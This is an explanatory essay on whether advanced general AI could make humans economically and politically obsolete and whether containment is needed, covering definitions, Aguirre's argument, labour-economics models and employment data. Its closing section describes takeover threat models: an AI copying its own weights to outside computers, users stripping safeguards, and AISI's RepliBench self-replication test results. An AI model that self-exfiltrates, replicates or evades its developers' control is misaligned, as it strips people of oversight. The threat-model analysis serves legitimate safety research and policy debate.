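# Whether advanced general AI could make humans obsolete, and whether containment is needed now

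## What do obsolescence and containment mean?

General artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work and can act without supervision. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it. Some researchers argue that it would make humans obsolete: machines would do people's work more cheaply, institutions would stop depending on people, and machines would eventually run the world. They conclude that governments should contain general AI before anyone builds or releases it. Some critics doubt that such AI is near, some expect human work to keep its value, and others think containment would do more harm than the technology would.

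Anthony Aguirre argued for containment in a short August essay, AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025). He is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Anthony Aguirre*, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. His argument depends on a few words that people in this debate use quite differently.

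### General AI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, the test is whether machines do most kinds of paid work better than people, with nobody directing each step. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 podcast interview with Patel, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described AGI as a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically ...", and possibly others. To test for it, he proposed that evaluators first give the system a very broad set of cognitive tasks. If it passed, they would look for any task that people can typically do and the machine can't. If a determined search found none, Legg would accept that AGI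 has probably arrived. His definition does not require the system to act on its own, or to do anything an employer would pay for.

Legg later divided AGI into grades, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do what most people can, while full AGI can also achieve exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories. The next level is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that "better than typical human performance" is a lower bar than the one he and Legg had discussed in public a year before. *A Definition of AGI* instead compares AI with a well-educated adult, and uses a psychological model of human cognition to make that standard measurable.

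In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence, a system that combines high autonomy (it acts independently), high generality (it works across many fields and adapts to new ones) and high intelligence (it is good at cognitive tasks). A chess program is intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that needs constant checking is general but not very autonomous. Only humans currently combine all three, and Aguirre thinks this combination would let machines replace people wholesale. To count as "full" AGI, a system would have to perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person could do.

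Autonomy is harder to reach than it may sound, because errors compound. Aguirre gives the example of a task with 20 steps that must all go right. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task correctly only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54).

The response to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, shows how much these definitions differ in practice. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he gave no specific definition, and Marcus replied that Astra still falls short of the conventional definitions.

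The published scores are consistent with both views. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions and that human testers solve almost completely. Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explained that the second set-up preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and have fixed rules.

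These numbers are not enough to meet the charter's standard. They measure the share of test tasks that Astra completed, not whether it outperforms paid workers at most economically valuable work, and a model that fails more than half of a set of multi-step workflows still seems to lack enough autonomy. It is harder to say whether Astra meets Legg's minimal grade. The ARC result removes one kind of task on which people used to beat machines easily, but someone would still have to run the long search for others. Analysts at the research firm Forrester go further and class Astra as an early form of "competent AGI". Their category allows for close supervision, however, while Aguirre's full AGI excludes systems that need it. Diario TI noted that the analysts concede that the model collaborates unreliably and learns only within a single session.

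The obsolescence argument depends on something close to Aguirre's version. If a person has to supervise an AI, that person still has a job and can stop it. But many other jobs could disappear if one person can supervise a hundred systems.

### Obsolescence

Economic obsolescence means that people can no longer earn a living wage from their work because machines do it more cheaply. Political obsolescence means that states and institutions no longer depend on people's work, consent or judgement. Replacement by a successor species would mean that machines became the dominant intelligence on Earth, and that humans either died out or lived on terms they did not set.

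People can become economically obsolete without becoming politically obsolete, and vice versa. Most pensioners earn no wage, yet governments court their votes. A whole country might live like that on income from automated firms. Its citizens would be economically obsolete but would keep political power, provided they could still vote out the government that distributed the money. By contrast, a ruler with automated police, tax offices and armed forces, who drew his revenue from a few large data centres, would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers. His subjects' consent would hardly matter to him, even if they still earned a decent living as nurses, cooks and builders.

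Neither condition requires a successor species. A small group of owners could use perfectly obedient machines to make everyone else unnecessary, leaving a very small number of humans in charge. Machines could also take control of the world's energy and weapons while people still paid one another for services such as haircuts.

In the AI Frontiers essay, Aguirre makes a related distinction between replacing humans and replacing humanity. He thinks machines have begun to replace humans, and points to machine-written text, companion chatbots with millions of users, and assistants that people consult for therapy and career advice. Replacing humanity would mean that we lose our position as the planet's dominant beings. His examples are good evidence that people will accept machines in roles that humans used to fill, but weak evidence about who will hold power later, because people chose all of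 these products and can still give them up.

Other writers use "obsolete" differently. Scheutz (2025), in *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?*, is concerned with self-sufficiency, when AI systems no longer need human help with their development, programming and operation. He thinks machines are certainly not there yet but sees signs that they are moving in that direction. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a superintelligence that reorganises the planet's resources with no regard for people, though they grant that nobody has shown empirically that AI can improve itself in the way this would require. They also criticise authors for treating AGI and superintelligence as interchangeable. The difference matters here because a machine could do an accountant's job without being anywhere near able to take over a country.

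### Containment

Containment, in its broad sense, is any measure that keeps general AI from acting or spreading beyond human control, or that stops developers from building AI that humans can't control. People use the word for measures with three separate purposes.

One form of containment is isolation, in which engineers run a system in a sealed computing environment, restrict its access to networks and keep the means to shut it down. Legg told Patel that containing or limiting a really capable system is "probably not a winning strategy", and that developers must instead give it sound ethical values from the start. A nephew of the mathematician Alan Turing made a similar objection in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, saying that once a system can communicate with other computers and distribute itself around the world, switching off one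 machine will not stop it. A system is also useful only through its contact with the outside world, so a perfectly sealed one would have little value to the company that paid for it.

Containment can also mean stopping a system's spread. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. To prevent spread, developers would have to guard the weights against theft, not publish them, and control who can use which systems and capabilities. OpenAI already does a little of this. It restricts Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to a small group of vetted users, according to Business Standard. Aguirre mostly has this sense of containment in mind when he writes of "uncontained" AGI.

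Finally, containment can mean limiting what developers build in the first place. The strict form is a hard limit, a legal ceiling that applies whatever safeguards a developer offers. Aguirre wants one for autonomous systems that are general and smarter than people, enforced partly through caps on computing power. A milder policy, pacing, slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but sets no final ceiling.

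Achieving one of these goals does not achieve the others. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell the system's labour to every employer in the country, so controls on spread would do nothing to prevent economic obsolescence. A ceiling on construction would prevent it, but it would also prevent whatever good the forbidden systems might have done. Even if the doubts about isolation are entirely right, they do not weaken the case for a rule against building the system, and if anything they strengthen it.

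### The argument in six premises

Aguirre writes in ordinary prose and does not number his steps, but his essay contains six claims:

1. Developers can build general AI soon. Aguirre cites executives at major AI companies who expect it within a decade, and the hundreds of billions of dollars going into the attempt.
2. It would spread, whether by open release, leak, theft or a system copying itself out, and some users would strip off its safeguards.
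3. It would outcompete people, because one machine's skill can pass to many others and more hardware makes them faster.
4. People could not reverse the change. By the time alarm became general, no human institution would have the power to alter course quickly.
5. That would be bad.
6. Workable limits exist, and governments must begin to impose them now.

The first four premises are forecasts, and each builds on the one before. If a reader gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. That is well short of the near-certainty in Aguirre's tone, but far too high to ignore if the outcome is permanent. To dismiss the argument, a critic therefore has to show that at least one of these four is very unlikely, or challenge the last two premises.

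Aguirre has a partial answer to doubts about timing. He asks anyone who doubts that AGI is coming to consider intent instead. If companies are trying very hard to do something that might endanger humankind, he argues, it is worth asking whether they should be. This gives people a reason for concern even if they aren't convinced that AGI is coming, but it does much less to show that the limits have to start now.

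Aguirre's argument depends heavily on the claim about spread. He calls succession by machines "virtually inevitable" if AGI is widely released, but concedes that a cooperative international effort could in principle build AGI and leave humans dominant. The essay therefore concludes that nobody should develop AGI until people can definitely keep it under control. Aguirre goes further in the longer *Keep the Future Human*, where he argues that many of the dangers remain even if researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. On that view, one careful company securing its model weights would not make people much safer.

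Aguirre gives the fifth premise surprisingly little defence. When asked what a world run by machines would be like for us, he answers that nobody knows whether it would be good, tolerable or hellish, and that the decision would no longer be ours. So the harm he can point to is the loss of that decision. Many people will find that enough, but someone who judges only by how well human lives go, and thinks machines might govern better than we do, will want a further argument.

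The sixth premise combines two claims, that limits would work and that they are needed now. A person might believe that limits would work but prefer to wait until general AI is closer, or want urgent action but doubt that any government could enforce a ceiling. The essay gives only a brief list of measures, including strong liability, safety and security standards, and control of the chips that advanced AI runs on.

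### Where the idea comes from

Most of these ideas predate the computer. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter dated 13 June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It treated the lever, the screw and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life". "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, in a passage that Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reproduced. His remedy was among the strictest limits anyone has proposed: "War to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them." It is unclear how seriously he meant this, and Integral World detects some irony. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) depicts a society that had destroyed every machine invented in the previous 300 years.

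In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) predicted that intellectuals would resist thinking machines because they feared for their jobs. He also argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", which he compared to *Erewhon*. In 1965 the mathematician Irving J. Good added that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would make it the last invention people ever needed to produce.

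The language of obsolescence in this subject comes from the philosopher Günther Anders. His *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "the obsolescence of man"), published in 1956 with a second volume in 1980, was mainly about human faculties falling behind the things humans make. He argued that people could now make things, above all the atomic bomb, whose effects they could not properly imagine. He also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being less perfect than the things they manufacture.

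Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might all produce things that copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

"Containment" in its current broad sense owes much to Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he used it to mean all the technical, legal and political means a society might use to control a technology and, if necessary, shut it down. He found the historical record discouraging, since useful technologies nearly always spread, but insisted that states had to try to contain AI and synthetic biology anyway. In a TED talk in April 2024, a month after becoming head of Microsoft's consumer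 AI division, he suggested thinking of AI as a new digital species, partly so that people would ask which boundaries to impose on it and which kinds of AI to allow at all.

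## Could human work lose its economic value?

Aguirre's third premise is that general AI would outcompete people. If it did so in the labour market, most people would lose the income they live on. Two centuries of automation have not had that effect. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. This may be because people kept finding new kinds of paid work, such as digital media marketing, which did not exist in 1950. But earlier machines took over only some tasks, while general AI, as Aguirre defines it, would leave very few tasks for people.

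### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often study automation by dividing work into tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small ones. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and reading their faces. Korinek and Suh rank these tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty, which rises as computing improves, and only people can do the harder ones.

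Dividing work into such small steps weakens the usual reassurance that new jobs will replace old ones. Prompt engineering was a new job, but Korinek and Suh think it consists of old mental steps, such as deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. If machines can do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

The model also assumes that tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits what the others can produce. Automation can therefore raise wages. A hospital that automates diagnosis still needs nurses to wash and turn patients, and each hour of their work becomes more valuable as the hospital diagnoses more patients.

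Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L the amount of labour and A the general level of technology. With the degree of complementarity in Korinek and Suh's simulations, output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

for as long as labour is scarce. The table below applies the formula to their starting values (A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1) and lets automation advance while capital stays fixed.

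| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 99% |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 82% |
| 61% (their starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

In this model, wages first rise because capital does more of the work and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They then fall because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. The fall ends when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), which is 82% here, so wages reach their floor while machines still cannot do 18% of tasks. Beyond that point, some people do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

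The table leaves out investment. In practice, firms build more machines as automation advances, which makes labour scarce again, so the path of wages depends on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never run out of harder ones. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
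- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, but capital catches up and they start growing again around year nine.

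Once machines can do every task, wages settle at the return on capital, however much is invested. With these parameters, that is about 64% below the starting wage. The economy grows by 18% a year, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

These are illustrations. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Their more important result is that wages depend heavily on the hardest tasks. If human work includes an endless supply of ever harder tasks, and machines take them over slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how difficult a task the human brain can do, which seems likely because the brain is finite, wages eventually collapse.

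Two of their extensions have opposite effects on wages. When they add a resource whose supply is fixed, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity after 25 years. When they let machines do research as well, technology improves so quickly that wages rise rapidly, although labour's share still declines. They did not combine the two extensions, and they expect that fixed resources would eventually limit research too.

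### A ceiling set by the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing can reproduce any given kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He defines AGI as a recipe for turning computing into any kind of work, an economic definition that Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise in *Discussion*.

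Suppose, with invented numbers, that $2 of computing can reproduce an hour of someone's work at the same quality. No employer will pay more than $2 for that hour, so a person who works 2,000 hours a year can earn at most $4,000. If the computing cost falls to 20 cents, that maximum falls to $400. Whether this is a disaster depends on prices. If cheap machine labour also cut all prices by nine-tenths, including food and rent, $400 would buy what $4,000 bought before. But food and housing need land and energy, which data centres also use, so their prices might fall much less or even rise.

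Restrepo's ceiling on wages is the computing needed to reproduce the hardest thing a worker does, multiplied by what an extra unit of computing adds to output. In his model, both numbers eventually settle at fixed positive values, so the ceiling stops falling. Wages never reach zero, because using a computer for one job always means not using it for another.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at its present level without limiting growth. His examples of bottlenecks are energy, food, logistics and science, while hospitality, crafts, literature and design are probably supplementary. He shows that machines eventually take on all the bottlenecks, sometimes alongside people. They may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. If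 a waiter's wage rose above the cost of a machine that could do the same work, the restaurant would buy the machine.

Labour's share of income therefore goes to zero here as well. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computers at about 10^21, and cites an estimate that computers could one day reach 10^54. The work of eight billion brains would be negligible next to that last figure. But by the same figures, the world's brains together still perform at least thousands of times as many operations a second as its computers. Labour's share would remain large until computing had grown enormously, unless better algorithms let a computer do a person's job with far less computing than a brain performs.

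Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn more in total than they did before AGI. He imagines a zone without AGI, where some workers carry on exactly as before. Since the economy is efficient, moving them there can't raise output. They must therefore already produce at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it, so their wages must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

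This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two models make different assumptions about what is scarce. Restrepo assumes that only human skill and computing are scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, today's wages are high partly because workers have plenty of ordinary capital, and AGI diverts that capital to tasks that no longer need people. Workers in a zone without AGI would have to compete with AGI firms for tools and land. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of many other finite resources, but he concedes that his proof fails once such resources matter. This is a large concession because producing food requires land.

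He describes two routes to this outcome. If computing is the constraint, machines take over tasks gradually, total wages keep rising, and workers in each occupation have time to move. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, wages rise and fall abruptly. People whose tasks machines can't yet do earn a premium, but lose it as soon as a new system can do the last of those tasks.

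### Horses and comparative advantage

Pessimists often compare workers to horses. Horse numbers fell steeply after motor vehicles arrived, although horses could still pull things as well as ever. Smith answered the comparison in his March 2024 post, which he republished with clarifications in 2026.

Smith's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer specialises in what it does best relative to the other things it could do. In his example, a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense to use the computing for engineering and leave the appointment to the human, because an hour of machine doctoring would mean losing $2,000 of engineering. Smith concludes that people might keep well-paid jobs even if machines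 were better at all of them.

The principle does guarantee some trade. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 1,000 engineering drawings or 100 letters, while a person can produce one drawing or one letter. The machine gives up ten drawings for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only one, so the person should write letters. If they trade at five drawings per letter, the person gets five drawings for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine's owner gives up five drawings for a letter instead of ten.

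But nobody will pay a person more for a letter than it costs to have the machine write it, which is the rent for a hundredth of an hour. If the machine rents for $1,000 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour, but if it rents for $50, the most they can earn is 50 cents. Someone who needs $3 an hour to survive could live comfortably on the first wage but would starve on the second, even though their comparative advantage is the same. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

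Smith rejects the reply that computing will become very cheap. He argues that as AI grows more abundant, society gets richer, and both demand for AI and the opportunity cost of using it for low-value work rise. This seems to confuse AI's total value with the value of an extra unit of computing. Water is worth a great deal in total, but an extra litre is worth very little. The value of an extra unit of computing can likewise fall while AI's total output grows, as happens in Restrepo's gradual transition. Smith's conclusion is easier to defend if technology keeps improving. When Restrepo lets AI do science in his model, each unit of computing becomes more productive over time, and his equations imply that wages rise with that productivity.

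Smith's qualifications bring him much closer to his critics than his title suggests. He writes that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A chip shortage would do that, and he notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. An energy shortage would not, because people need energy too. Horses lost out because they needed city land and human labor, and their owners found more profitable uses for both. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or food.

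A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point more bluntly: if machines do more with the resources that keep a person alive, spending those resources on machines would be more productive. Horses had no say in how resources were used, but Smith expects that governments would step in before people starved. In his 2026 clarification, he recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Smith therefore combines a leading economic argument against obsolescence with support for a limit on AI's growth, though a much looser one than Aguirre's.

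### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks they could. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation in which output depends on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Software that can do any job in effect adds a vast number of workers to L. If people can copy the software faster than they can build factories, roads and railways, each additional worker adds less to output and the wage falls.

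Barnett gives no realistic values for a and b, so the values used here are invented. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 belonging to land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset that fall. Barnett accepts that AI would speed up construction and research, and he thinks wages might well hold up for many years after AGI arrives.

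Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because he expects technical progress to slow down eventually. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so at some point innovation must stop compensating for scarce land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth under similar conditions pushed wages down to subsistence. They could not stay below it for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. If machines can replace people entirely, the lowest sustainable wage becomes the cost of running a machine, which Barnett expects to be less than the cost of feeding a person who could do the same work.

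He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He calls these figures guesses. They don't come from the equation, and they include factors it leaves out, such as laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer to hire people. The argument about physical limits gives some support to the 2125 figure, though a limit that takes thousands of years to reach has little bearing on that date. The 2045 figure depends on when AGI arrives and on whether machines multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they work with, and he offers little evidence for that. He mainly contrasts the supply of computing, which doubles every few years, with the difficulty of doubling America's railway network.

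### What could keep people's incomes up

Machines might remain unable to do some essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's framework, since movement and touch have proved much harder for machines than arithmetic. If computing is limited, a very high cost of automating such tasks is enough to preserve human work. If computing grows without limit, human work survives only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. That condition contradicts Restrepo's first premise, and it's hard to think of a physical task that people can do but no conceivable robot could.

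*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different bottleneck, which is checking the machines' work. If firms deploy far more AI labour than people can verify, some of its output will look useful but gradually damage the economy. Firms would then need people to set goals, verify results and accept legal liability. This fits the way many firms use AI now. In the longer run, the argument depends on AI remaining unreliable, because a machine that matched human experts in every field would also match them at checking. The need for people to accept liability could last longer, since the law decides who can be held liable.

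Customers may also prefer to have a human do the work. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when full automation was possible. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a good enough alternative. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Many people probably would not, but some would. They would be paying partly for the presence of a person, which no amount of computing can reproduce, so Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply.

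If people always spent 10% of their income on services that only humans could provide, labour's share of income would settle at 10% instead of zero, and wages would grow along with the economy. Starting from a labour share of 66%, total output would have to reach 6.6 times its current level before those services alone paid workers as much as all work pays now. That would take about 11 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and almost a century at 2%. Korinek and Suh warn that the preference for human services could weaken. If machine judges were demonstrably fairer, for example, it would be hard to justify letting biased human judges decide on people's liberty.

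A government could preserve human work by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a planner in their baseline AGI scenario did this to maximise wage growth. The planner would not intervene for the first 14 years but would then slow automation, and wages would rise instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost all of the output it could have had.

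Finally, people can live on income from capital. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but expect most people to be far better off because they would have other income, such as from investments. They have a stake in this conclusion, because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, and they published the piece on its blog. Still, high returns would reduce the savings people need. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital earns 40% a year after depreciation, so savings of $75,000 would yield $30,000 a year. At a more familiar 5%, the same income would require $600,000.

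Someone with no savings gets nothing at either rate. Korinek and Suh's model can't show who would be left without income, because a single household owns all the capital and does all the work. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. Barnett also expects people to have income from investments, welfare and charity, but warns that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. All of these incomes depend on laws, and whether people without wages could still defend those laws is a political question.

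### Employment since ChatGPT

Unlike the models, which assume AGI, the available data show the effects of chatbots and coding tools. In a prominent paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026, updated in August), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, which handles payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compare employment across the groups and by age.

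They find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

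Young people's employment has fallen mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, not because workers are leaving at a noticeably higher rate. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at codified knowledge, such as that found in textbooks, and weaker at tacit knowledge, which comes from years of practice. If so, beginners lose out because much of what they offer an employer comes from books.

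Remote work is one rival explanation. Many jobs that a language model can help with are also jobs people can do from home, and firms whose staff rarely meet may be reluctant to hire beginners who need training. But the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data by occupation. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why hiring fell where AI automates tasks but held up where it assists workers. High interest rates could also discourage hiring, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The pattern also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations.

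Other checks are less favourable to the AI explanation. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education. Graduates could be struggling for some other reason, or AI exposure could be affecting them through their education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The sample has a relatively high share of large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. They describe the findings as patterns and don't claim that AI caused them.

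Critics think even that gives AI too large a role. Fortune (2026) reported that they objected as soon as the original version appeared in August 2025. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but call the diagnosis flawed. But a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites other researchers who found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, so any decline earlier that year almost certainly had another cause. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

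None of this can settle whether full automation would destroy wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Wages in that economy would rise for decades, until shortly before the collapse. Both optimists and pessimists would therefore predict steady employment in 2026. The decline among young workers is only weak evidence for the pessimists, since it could be the start of a general decline or a single adjustment to one new tool. Firms also take time to reorganise around new technology, so hiring may lag behind what AI can already do.

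The models and the data measure different things. In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, everyone who wants work has it, and only wages adjust. In the ADP records, employment has adjusted while base pay has hardly responded. Evidence of economic obsolescence would have to include falling pay for experienced workers across many occupations, a steep drop in labour's share of income while output grew quickly, and wages falling along with the price of computing.

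## How could people lose their say over the future?

People who lose their wages still have votes, property and the ability to protest, so economic obsolescence alone would not put machines in charge. Researchers have described two ways people might also lose control. In a sudden spread, a general AI escapes its developer's control, multiplies and comes to dominate, perhaps within a few years. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems do roughly what their owners ask, but people slowly lose influence because companies and governments no longer need them.

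### How a general AI could spread

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Aguirre describes a chain of events that begins when an AI system is openly released, leaked or stolen, or copies its own weights to outside computers (self-exfiltration). Once users have removed the restrictions, the copies make money, rent computers, run more copies and redesign themselves, until they make most of the decisions that matter.

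Some companies have said they want to publish such a system. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in early 2024 that his company would build general AI and "open source" it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced the same aim in early 2025. But a company that had a system able to do most paid work might well prefer to rent it out. Leaks and theft are harder to rule out, since both have happened to earlier models.

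Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some warning. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it. With a year's lag, a bank could use the stronger closed models to find and repair faults in its software, but with a month's lag it could do very little. The lag only delays the problem. AISI notes that the cost of building a system with a given level of ability has fallen quickly. A thief who copies the newest closed model removes the lag altogether.

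Few dispute that users could remove the restrictions, and AISI found that they can do so cheaply. The developer can't fix this afterwards because it no longer controls the copies. AISI reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills by leaving certain material out of its training, though it is unclear how well this works. A general AI could presumably learn much of the missing material later, as a human expert would.

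AISI has also tested whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet. Its RepliBench tests cover getting money and computing power, obtaining model weights, installing them on new machines, and remaining on those machines. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

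AISI nevertheless thinks that models are unlikely to manage this in real conditions. It ran the tests in sealed environments and, where possible, used imitation payment services and cloud providers. It also tested each skill separately, and does not claim that a model that passes every test could carry out the whole sequence. When AISI introduced RepliBench, the five models it tested could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled with the identity checks that financial services require.

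A model with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. But software can try again, and one success may be enough. The results are also more than a year old and probably understate what newer models such as Astra can do. They don't show whether a model would try to copy itself, but people might tell it to. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre points out that people would have every motive to release self-copying agents with orders to make money and send it to a cryptocurrency wallet.

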